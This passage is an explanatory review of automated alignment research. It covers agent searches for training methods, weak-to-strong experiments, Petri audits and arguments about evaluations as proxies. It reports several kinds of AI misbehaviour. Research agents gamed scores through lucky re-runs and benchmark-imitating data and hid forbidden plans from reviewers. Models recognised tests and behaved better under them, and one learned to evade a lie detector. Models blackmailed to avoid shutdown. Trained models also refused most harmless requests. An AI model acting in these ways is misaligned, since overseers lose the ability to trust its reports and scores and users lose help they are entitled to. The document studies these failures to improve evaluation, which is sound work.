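The likely reason is that the new items changed the problems but not how the researchers built the dataset. If each competition problem also comes with several proposed solutions, the most common answer is still a good guess. Harder programs may still come from the same language models, and an agent can still run them. A distribution-shift test can only reveal dependence on something it changes.

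This is a problem for alignment researchers, who often create new test scenarios by changing the topic and keeping the template. If a model can recognise the template, researchers learn little from a good score on the new topic. Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents search on several domains and datasets at once, then testing the resulting methods on entirely new datasets.

### From chat to mathematics and code

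Wen and colleagues ran a test of this kind by applying two methods from the chat search to the mathematics and coding datasets. They could tune the hyperparameters but not add or remove components. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

The PGR of 0.94 on mathematics is the best evidence that the search found a real improvement, because a method that had only adapted to particular chat questions would gain nothing on mathematics. The score may still be somewhat too high, depending on how the researchers chose the hyperparameters. If they tried 20 equally good settings and kept the one with the best test PGR, luck would raise the score by as much as about 0.13 on the hypothetical 1,000-item test set described earlier. That is far less than the gap between 0.94 and the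 baselines, most of which scored around 0.2.

The failure on code looks like distribution shift, which could explain it without overfitting. The method that failed relies heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics.

The best method's drop from 0.97 on chat to 0.47 on code is harder to explain. The method may work less well on code, or luck and adaptation to the chat data may have raised the chat score, or both. Telling these explanations apart would require a score on fresh chat data.

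### One method on a production model

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with Anthropic's production training system and a different set of chat preferences. The best configuration raised the score on the held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

Anthropic's announcement describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, and Clark and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeat this. According to the full report, the trial used a different method, which had scored 0.78 on the original chat data. The trial is therefore not evidence that the 0.97 method fails in production.

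The method tries to correct the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It first asks the untrained strong model which of two answers is better, with several wordings of the question and the answers in both orders. It then estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the strong model's choice. The student trains on the corrected labels, and its predictions then help correct the labels again.

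Suppose the teacher prefers answer B and is right 60% of the time on such examples, while the strong model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better. The combined probability for A is

0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%,

so the method overrules the teacher. If the strong model gives A only a 52% chance, the same formula gives 42%, and the teacher's label stands.

Something like the 52% case seems to have happened with Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues report that the base model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect their way of asking for these preferences was too simple, because the model had to choose A or B in a single token. Letting it reason first might have produced stronger preferences, but they didn't try this.

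On that account, the failure is another case of distribution shift, because the method depended on a signal that was strong in the original setting but weak in the new one. The trial can't confirm this, because the model, the data and the training system all changed at once. Some of the original 0.78 may also have been luck, although selection bias alone is unlikely to make a useless method appear to close three quarters of the gap.

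Using small models to make a search cheaper may also lead researchers to discard methods that would have worked at full scale, and no test of the winning methods would reveal the loss. Wen and colleagues note that ideas involving reinforcement learning, or learning from examples in the prompt, mostly failed because the small models weren't capable enough, and might work on larger ones.

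## Automated searches on ten alignment failures

Four months after the weak-to-strong experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents search for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures, all of which public benchmarks already measure. For each failure, the agents searched on several benchmarks at once, as Wen and colleagues had recommended. They proposed 1,601 ways to train small open models. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, and the trained models also behaved better in tests that the search had not used.

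Chen and colleagues first released the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The data better support their later, weaker wording, which drops "reliably" from the title, limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, and changes "preserving" a model's general capability to "largely preserving" it.

### How the search works

Each search covers one failure. Four agents first survey the literature. Five research agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then work in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stop improving. Each of them repeats these steps:

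1. The agent reads the survey, the leaderboard and the other agents' findings, and picks a method to try.
2. It writes a short paper that sets out the method, the reasons for it, the training data and the settings, but no results. The system then freezes this paper.
3. One AI reviewer reads the code and rejects it if it uses benchmark data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model. Another checks that the code does what the paper describes.
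4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and returns the overall score and the result on each benchmark, but no test items.
6. The agent posts the result and the code to a shared forum, then starts a fresh session with only its notes.

Freezing the paper stops an agent from inventing a new rationale after the result comes in. It also gives people a readable record of far more methods than they could rerun. But it doesn't make the search a preregistered experiment, because the agents write each paper after reading all the earlier scores.

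Chen and colleagues overstate their case when they write that an agent that never sees the test items "cannot overfit a benchmark". The coin-tossing attack on a leaderboard needs only scores, and here five agents share exact scores on benchmarks that average about 200 items, with a minimum of 25. These conditions favor adaptive overfitting, so the size of the effect has to be estimated from the later tests.

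### One score from several benchmarks

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the distance to a perfect score the training covers:

gap closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

A model that goes from 50% to 80% has closed 60% of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. For three benchmarks, that means multiplying the three shares and taking the cube root. If the model doesn't improve on one of them, the product is zero. These invented results show the effect:

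| Gap closed on A | On B | On C | Plain average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 10% | 57% | 40% |
| 80% | 80% | 1% | 54% | 19% |
| 80% | 80% | 0% | 53% | 0% |

An agent scored by the geometric mean gains most by improving its weakest benchmark. Under a plain average, it could neglect benchmark C and still score higher than the balanced method in the first row.

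In the sycophancy search, the winning method closed 68% of the gap on a benchmark about biased feedback and 33% on one about personal disputes. Its overall score, a geometric mean of three benchmarks, was 26%, which implies only about 8% on the third. A plain average would have been about 36%.

The drawback is that the geometric mean magnifies noise near zero. Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and does nothing for the third, which has 200 questions and an untrained score of 50%. If the method scores one standard error higher on the third by chance, it gains 3.5 points, or 7% of the gap, and the overall score rises from 0 to 36%.

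### Results on the ten failures

The target models had between two and seven billion parameters. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose the model with the most room to improve. The percentages therefore come from different models and different benchmarks, and they don't show which failure is easiest to fix. The last column gives the size of a larger model, relative to the target, on which they tried the selected method again:

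| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Methods proposed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% | 216 | 2× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 177 | 2× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 200 | 2.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% | 125 | 4.7× |
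| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | 209 | 3.7× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 169 | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 150 | 1.8× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is processing | 79% | 149 | 2× |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | 162 | 4.5× |
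| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 44 | 2× |

These scores come from the benchmarks that the agents were optimising, so they include some luck. The held-out benchmarks are better evidence. For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never optimised. The leaderboard ranking didn't use held-out scores, so selection can't explain the result. The held-out tests vary in difficulty, though. For power seeking, the test was a new set of games from a benchmark the agents had optimised, while for prompt injection it was a different kind of task, in which the model uses tools.

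The larger models provide a further check. Chen and colleagues ran each selected method again on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the target, and the held-out gain persisted. In four cases the larger model came from a different developer. A method that had won only because of a lucky seed would probably have failed here, because the new model needed a new training run. (The largest of these models still had only 14 billion parameters.)

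Instruction-following fell alongside the safety gains for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, but with 200 or 300 test items for each, a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. Each drop alone is within the noise, but if the tests were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. The tests are not fully independent, since some searches started from the same model, but a real loss is still the most likely explanation.

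### Climbing one benchmark at a time

To test whether the mix of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues ran a prompt-injection search that scored methods on only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% on one of the two other benchmarks from the original search and −11.9% on the other, where it made the model worse.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the method had learned surface features of one benchmark. However, one of their charts shows that the same method closed 69.4% of the gap on the held-out benchmark, a result their text leaves out. The method therefore carried over very well to one new test and not at all to two others. A single held-out benchmark guarantees little, since a researcher who had checked only that one would have approved the method.

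A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a clearer result. Three eight-agent teams each optimized for a different benchmark, training and scoring 453 methods in total, and every team improved on its own benchmark. When Chen and colleagues tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks that the team had not optimized for, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

Luck can't explain gains as large as 70% of the gap. The methods probably made the models better at one kind of prompt, and the models would keep much of that gain on fresh items of the same kind. The failure on other benchmarks therefore looks more like distribution shift than adaptive overfitting, although only testing on fresh items from the original benchmark could distinguish the two.

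Optimising for a single benchmark also made a familiar shortcut more attractive. A model can resist every jailbreak by refusing almost everything, so the experiment included a separate check on harmless requests. On one benchmark, the methods that failed this check closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those that passed. The most extreme model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Using several benchmarks protects against a shortcut only if it scores badly on at least one of them. More jailbreak benchmarks wouldn't have helped here, because refusing everything scores well on all of them.

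### Petri as the final test

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In each audit, an auditor model simulates users and tools, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic later handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit.

In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge. The auditor had to invent new scenarios for each failure, and the judge rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, with 10 as the worst. The trained models scored better than the untrained ones for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The larger models showed the same pattern. Nobody used these audits to choose a method, so picking one that scored well by chance can't have exaggerated the improvement.

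The scores are easier to interpret as comparisons than as absolute levels. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that the values depend on how many of the scenarios could bring out the behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. It also warns that capable models often recognise a test and behave better during it. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) compared audits for reward hacking with transcripts of real use. The audit transcript passed as the real one only 4.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised this to 32.8%. Models with a few billion parameters are probably less likely to notice such differences, so this is a bigger concern for audits of frontier models.

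Chen and colleagues also used Petri to check whether a higher benchmark score meant better behaviour. For two failures, they ranked all the methods that had a positive score and passed the capability checks, then audited four of them 100 times each:

| Model | Deception audit | Prompt-injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
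| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. On deception, the top-ranked method did no better than the one near the middle, and the method near the bottom did worse than no training, even though its benchmark score was positive.

Chen and colleagues offer three explanations. The benchmarks may only be able to encourage a limited amount of general improvement, the small models may already be about as safe as half an hour of training can make them, or the gains may continue too slowly to be visible across four methods. Selection bias could have the same effect. The experiment is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

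On average, a search reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter of its attempts. Later attempts added the rest, while the methods became more complicated. If the audit results hold for other failures, a team could stop much earlier and lose little real safety.

The benchmark score can even rank two methods in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues repeated two searches but allowed only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. On sycophancy, the winning surprising method closed 34% of the gap, against 23% for the ordinary search's winner, yet it did worse in the Petri audit and was barely better there than the untrained model. On power seeking, both winners closed 41%, but the surprising one was far safer in the audit. Two methods with the same score can therefore behave very differently in conversation, though these single searches don't show whether novelty helps or hurts.

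### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to describe a training method for one of seven failures. The team then implemented each idea and trained the model with three seeds. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

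The people could not see a score and try again, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. How much luck a winner gains depends on the benchmarks. Suppose there are three benchmarks with 200 questions each, an untrained score of 50% on each, and 150 equally good methods with a true score of 80%. The best of them would then overstate the gap it closed by about nine points. (The real figure is probably lower, because the methods differed in quality.)

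A nine-point difference would matter on deception, where the best human idea closed 68% of the gap and the agents' best closed 82%, but it would hardly matter on jailbreaks, where the figures were 10% and 67%. Every human idea for reward hacking and social bias scored zero. A method scores zero if even one benchmark doesn't improve or if it fails a capability check, so a zero doesn't mean the idea was useless. An agent that scores zero can find the cause and try again, which the human researchers could not do.

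Anthropic presents the deception result as 85% for the agents against 20% for human researchers. The 85% is the average of the winners from several complete searches, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. The difference between the agents' winner and the best human idea is much smaller. The two ideas were also similar. Both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The agents' version added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model would learn to correct only the false ones.

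The ratio of hourly rates also exaggerates how much agents save. Chen and colleagues put an agent at about $4 an hour and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. But the $4 covers only model calls, whereas the $22 an hour for the earlier weak-to-strong agents included computing. The $4 also excludes the work people did to choose and check benchmarks. Five agents working for 48 hours would use $960 in model calls. Training 150 methods takes 75 GPU-hours, and if evaluation takes as long as training, computing adds about $450 at $3 per GPU-hour. A full search would then cost about $1,400, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time. The agents are still cheap, because the search tests 150 methods, while the researcher's eight hours produce one untested idea.

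Starting from human ideas didn't help the agents either. Chen and colleagues compared 30 searches that began from a human idea with 30 that didn't, and found similar scores. This is more convincing than their tests of other parts of the system, which relied on one search each. For example, the best sycophancy score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when the agents could not read each other's results, but repeated searches under the same conditions differed by more than that. Testing how best to search therefore requires many full searches, even when a single run is cheap.

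### Lucky re-runs and other cheating

After each search, an AI monitor read the full record of what the agents did, including their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious cases and confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Some cases fell into more than one category:

- In 26 cases, an agent submitted the same method again in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
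- In 10 cases, an agent built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark.
- In 8 cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

None of these attempts became a winning method. Only one reached the top three of its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well.

The monitor may have missed some cases because it relies partly on agents revealing their intentions. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

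Removing the re-runs also does little to reduce the overall effect of luck. An agent can change one unimportant setting and submit the method again, which gives it a new chance at a lucky score without breaking any rule. With about 150 attempts per search, most of the luck in the winning score probably comes from such legitimate attempts. Frozen papers don't help, because they record each attempt but don't set how many there should be.

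A better remedy is to re-run the leading methods openly. Retraining the top ten with five seeds each would take 25 GPU-hours, a third of the training time for a typical search. These methods would still need fresh test items.

### When the audit becomes the target

In the main study, the agents were much more capable than the models they trained. Chen and colleagues also tested a weaker agent on a stronger model, which is closer to how a company might use such agents to align a successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Opus was only slightly stronger, scoring 158 on a general capability index against Sonnet's 156.

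Sonnet could create training data but not change the training method. It worked on all ten failures at once, and the system rejected any attempt that made one of them significantly worse, increased refusals of harmless requests, or made the model more likely to recognise a test. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

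These scores come from Petri, the same audit on which Sonnet was trying to improve scores, so they are not an independent test. The 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts on that audit and may reflect both selection bias and adaptation to the particular auditor and judge. The released model had much broader training, and its score was not selected in this way, so the real difference between the two models is probably larger than seven points. The small number of examples is impressive, but the result also needs an independent test, because the full training has to cover many behaviours that the audit doesn't measure.

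In two week-long searches, agents optimised against Petri on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, again working on ten failures together. On the smaller model, the best accepted attempt scored 21.6, but a rejected one reached 48.0. The model it produced had learned the same shortcut as in the jailbreak experiment and refused harmless requests more often. Of the 73 rejected attempts on the smaller model, 69 failed for this reason.

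The winners of both searches barely passed the same check. In a search with hundreds of attempts, some models that refuse slightly too much will pass by luck, and they may well have the highest safety scores. Selection bias can therefore affect the safeguards as well as the score. Chen and colleagues could reduce this bias by checking the winner again on new harmless requests. To test the safety gains independently, they would also need scenarios that the search had not used, preferably with a different auditor and judge.

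## Arguments about tests that stand in for alignment

The best methods from the searches on ten alignment failures mostly also worked on held-out benchmarks and in Petri audits, which is good evidence against overfitting. But these are still tests, and a company that deploys a model wants to know how it will behave with real users and tools. A score can hold up on any number of new test items without showing that. Some researchers therefore think that the statistics of test-set reuse don't address the main danger of fast alignment research.

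### From a score to a deployed system

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes safety scores as proxies of proxies. Researchers turn an abstract idea such as honesty into a set of scenarios, then reduce the model's answers to a number. Adding test items makes the number more precise but doesn't fix a poor choice of scenarios. In the sycophancy example, the model that never changes its answers would still get a perfect score if the test had ten thousand trivia questions.

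The model is also only one part of what people use. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffolding around it (prompts, memory, tools and interface), and C is the context, including the users and their overseers. In the paper's example, one medical system passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model, while another makes the same model first ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies. The two systems behave differently, but a test of the model alone would give the same result for both.

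The logic is sound, but it doesn't establish how much S and C matter in practice. An experiment in the same paper suggests that they sometimes matter a lot. Coders rated 180 transcripts from three leading models without knowing which of four kinds of scaffolding each model had used. Instructions meant to help users check the answers raised one model's rating for this kind of help to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. None of the 16 benchmarks the researchers reviewed scored whether an answer helps the user check it.

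More encouragingly, *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports that scores on 37 alignment behaviours share a general factor, so a model that does well on some will probably do well on others. But optimising for one measure can break such a correlation. When Chen and colleagues' three jailbreak teams each optimised for one benchmark, scores on the other benchmarks hardly changed. A factor that describes how existing models differ may not predict a model's other scores after an agent has made 150 attempts to raise one.

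### Selecting with a test and training against it

How strongly a passed test indicates alignment also depends on how the model came to pass it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 post about using tests in training, recounts an example that Matt MacDermott published in March 2025. A developer has a long list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model is enough to make that model pass.

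Suppose the developer trains 100 models from random ideas, of which 10 are aligned and 90 are misaligned, and tests each one at the end. Nine of the aligned models pass, and so do nine of the misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead makes passing the test part of the training objective, training makes the small change, almost every misaligned model passes, and the chance falls back to about 10%.

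The 50% figure relies on generous assumptions. If only 1% of ideas work, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the odds of alignment from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2%.

Repeated attempts don't weaken the test in MacDermott's example. If the developer discards each failure and tries another random idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, whether it took one attempt or forty. Cheap runs make it likely that some model will pass (98% within 20 attempts), but that model's chance of being aligned is still 50%.

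This is true only if the ideas succeed or fail independently. At the opposite extreme, there might be a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If one model has failed before it, the failure and the pass cancel out, and the chance is 10%. After two failures, it is about 1%. Research agents may be close to this extreme. In Chen and colleagues' sycophancy search, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, so a flaw in that approach would affect nearly all of them.

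### When each idea builds on the last result

Research agents, too, look at a result and change the method rather than drawing ideas at random. The effect of this on the 50% is inferred by extending MacDermott's example to cheap iteration, and no experiment has measured it.

Suppose the developer revises each failed method until its model passes, instead of discarding it. Of the 100 original models, 81 are misaligned and fail. Some revisions will remove the cause of the misalignment, while others will change only what the test detects. The result depends on the mix:

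| Revisions that remove the cause | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| All | 91% |
| Half | 51% |
| One in ten | 18% |
| None | 10% |

Revising failures therefore beats discarding them only if at least about half of the revisions are real fixes. If the test is easy to circumvent, most revisions probably won't be real fixes. The figure then falls towards 10% even though the test is never part of the training objective, just as it does when the developer trains against the test.

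A few hundred runs may do less damage than direct training, which adjusts the model at every step. Studies elsewhere have found mild overfitting, but they measured how far scores fell on new test items. A model that has learned to get around a test would pass new items too, so those findings offer little reassurance here.

### Which tests to train on and which to keep back

Training on a test can still be worthwhile. The odds that a passing model is aligned are the odds before the test, multiplied by how many times more likely an aligned model is to pass than a misaligned one. Training on the test reduces that multiplier, but it may also produce more aligned models. If it raised their share from 10% to 60%, the developer would be better off than with the 50% from selection, even if passing the test no longer gave any evidence of alignment.

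*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of language models, as saying that all model training applies pressure to some proxy for good behaviour. The practical choice is which proxies to train on and which to reserve for evaluation. The post argues that a reserved test is most useful when it fails in different cases from the tests used in training, and adds little if the same trick fools both.

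The quality of the test matters too. The post describes an experiment in which the research group FAR used a lie detector to label training data. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, one kind of reinforcement learning produced models that evaded it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, the models lied less than 25% of the time. The result comes from a single dataset, but it suggests that training against an accurate enough test can teach honesty instead of concealment.

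Chen and colleagues made both choices with Petri, keeping it in reserve in their main study and optimising against it in later searches.

### Ten papers that share one assumption

A decision to deploy a very capable model would rest on a whole body of research, not one test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, considers what could go wrong if AI agents did most of that research. In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps people estimate the probability that the next generation is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

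Researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, partly because nobody can safely put a dangerous model where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. They then have to judge what the results mean for the real system. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", which means it has no clear criteria for success and human judgement on it is systematically flawed.

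Training on human approval can also concentrate an agent's errors where reviewers miss them. Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80, and training removes 90% of the noticeable ones. That leaves eight noticeable errors and 20 hidden ones. The papers have improved, but reviewers would now miss 71% of the errors instead of 20%. If they judged quality by the errors they found, they would think the agent had become ten times more reliable, when the total had fallen by less than three quarters. (These numbers are invented.)

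Some of the errors would also be unlike those humans make. In an example from the paper, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

Even correct papers can mislead when people combine them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but share an assumption about how AI agents work. To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. A model that isn't scheming passes every paper's test. A scheming model passes half the time if the paper's assumption is right and always if it is wrong, and each assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the model passes every test, the remaining probability that it is scheming is:

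| Papers | Each has its own assumption | All share one assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 14% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 9.2% |
| 100 | Practically 0 | 9.1% |

If n tests rest on separate assumptions, a scheming model passes all of them with probability 0.55ⁿ. If they share one assumption, the probability is 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.1, which never falls below 0.1. Cheap runs make it easy to produce another ninety papers that share the assumption of the first ten, but they would add almost nothing. A single paper with a different assumption would cut the risk that a passing model is scheming from 9% to 5%.

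In most sciences, researchers eventually discover such mistakes when later experiments fail. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, which physicists abandoned after new experiments and the theory of relativity. In alignment, researchers might not discover the mistake until a misaligned model is deployed, and by then it might be too late to correct it.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the institute's alignment team, describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A developer who wants an AI to make money can let it trade with virtual money, then with real money, and each step measures success fairly directly at a tolerable risk. Alignment researchers may have no intermediate steps between a safe proxy and the real thing.

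### The case for speed

Chen and colleagues respond to this argument by choosing problems that they think largely avoid it. Their searches judge methods on benchmarks fixed in advance, so the result doesn't depend on whether a reviewer finds a paper persuasive. But people still have to judge whether the benchmarks are good. Chen and colleagues accept that their tests are "only proxies for deployment misalignment", and they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

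In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) is fairly optimistic about checking empirical alignment research because much of it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating.

Jan Leike of Anthropic, a co-author of the weak-to-strong experiment, makes a broader case for speed in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Leike argues that researchers can already measure progress in several areas of alignment and that simple fixes work well. For example, adding some training data reduced agentic misalignment, which included blackmailing people to avoid shutdown, to about zero in Anthropic's models from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Models that recognise tests could score misleadingly well. But after Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, the final model was less aware of them and less misaligned.

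Deployment also provides some feedback on current models. When a commenter asked whether developers were treating only the symptoms of misalignment, Leike pointed to several other sources of evidence, including the millions of people who use the models every day. That is a good answer for models whose mistakes people can notice and survive. Leike concedes that alignment will get harder once people can't understand what models do, because researchers will then be optimising for evaluations they can neither inspect nor fully trust.

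If agents have poor judgement about which ideas are promising, Leike suggests letting them try many and replicate the most interesting results many times. Cheap runs make this affordable, and the replications would expose results that depended on a lucky random seed. They would not expose a flawed assumption that all the runs share, because twenty replications with the same flawed measure will probably give the same wrong answer. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the AI Security Institute paper, raised correlated errors in a comment on the essay. Leike agreed that this was a concern but expected people to keep reviewing important results for some time and to tell agents to avoid the errors they found. This would help with errors that people can recognise.

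### Evaluation design as the new bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude from the weak-to-strong experiment that the main bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. Their results support this. The agents raised the score quickly, but they found shortcuts that nobody had predicted, and one of the agents' leading methods brought no clear gain on a production model.

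If they are right, making training runs cheaper will help less and less. Agents could design the evaluations too, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that any flaw in an agent's metric would spread to all the research that optimises for it. If people design the evaluations instead, human time again limits how fast research can go. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic evaluation. They also expect some failures to appear only during agentic work lasting days, and testing for those would make each run slow again.

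Cheap runs could help researchers test the evaluations themselves. The sycophancy researcher could train 50 models to never change their answers and count how many pass. If five do, the estimated pass rate for misaligned models is 10%, as in MacDermott's example, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. With the example's other numbers unchanged, the probability that a passing model is aligned could then be anywhere from about 31% to 75%. Even this range assumes that the planted flaw resembles flaws that arise naturally.

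Others think better metrics are the wrong goal. In a discussion of *Towards alignment auditing as a numbers go up science*, a critic argued that junior researchers should try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, not optimise proxies that someone else designed. Wen and colleagues share part of this worry. They can still understand their agents' ideas, but expect that optimising only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

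### Disagreements about facts and about risk

A commenter on the forum summary of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, accepted that much AI research will be unreliable but expected readers to allow for that. The commenter predicted that people would treat millions of AI-written papers as if they were thousands of human ones. The main harm would then be lost productivity, not false confidence.

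Whether this is enough depends on how readers discount the evidence. In the calculation with a shared assumption, a reader who counts ten papers as three independent ones estimates a 14% risk, which is more cautious than the correct 9%. But a reader who counts a hundred papers as ten estimates 0.3%, which is far too low. Discounting in proportion to the number of papers stops working as papers accumulate, so readers would have to find out which assumptions the papers share.

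Another commenter, who works on testing physical AI systems, thinks that Bowkis and colleagues overstate the problem, because engineers can measure how many of the relevant situations their tests have covered and turn each failure they find into a routine check. The commenter accepts that these methods don't solve the problem of correlated evidence or show that a proxy is relevant to alignment.

Much of the dispute is about factual questions. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* raises two of them: how much of today's empirical work will carry over to superhuman AI, and whether models will improve gradually. Gradual improvement would give developers more chances to discover a bad assumption while models are still too weak to do great harm. Leike expects the transition to automated research to be gradual, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that even then, one new ability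 could invalidate many papers at once.

Researchers could test some of these points now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so that the right answers are known. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with agents' help.

People who agree on the facts could still disagree about what to do. If the evidence leaves a 9% chance that a model is scheming, one developer may refuse to deploy it because the harm could be irreversible, while another may deploy it because a competitor is about to release something riskier. Bowkis and colleagues want agents to do hard-to-supervise work reliably the first time, since a mistake could be catastrophic. Leike worries that faster AI progress may leave little time to solve the problem. *Should We Train Against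 (CoT) Monitors?* advises developers not to deploy a model they have caught scheming, but quotes a warning that people who see a large risk in waiting may find this rule unacceptable.
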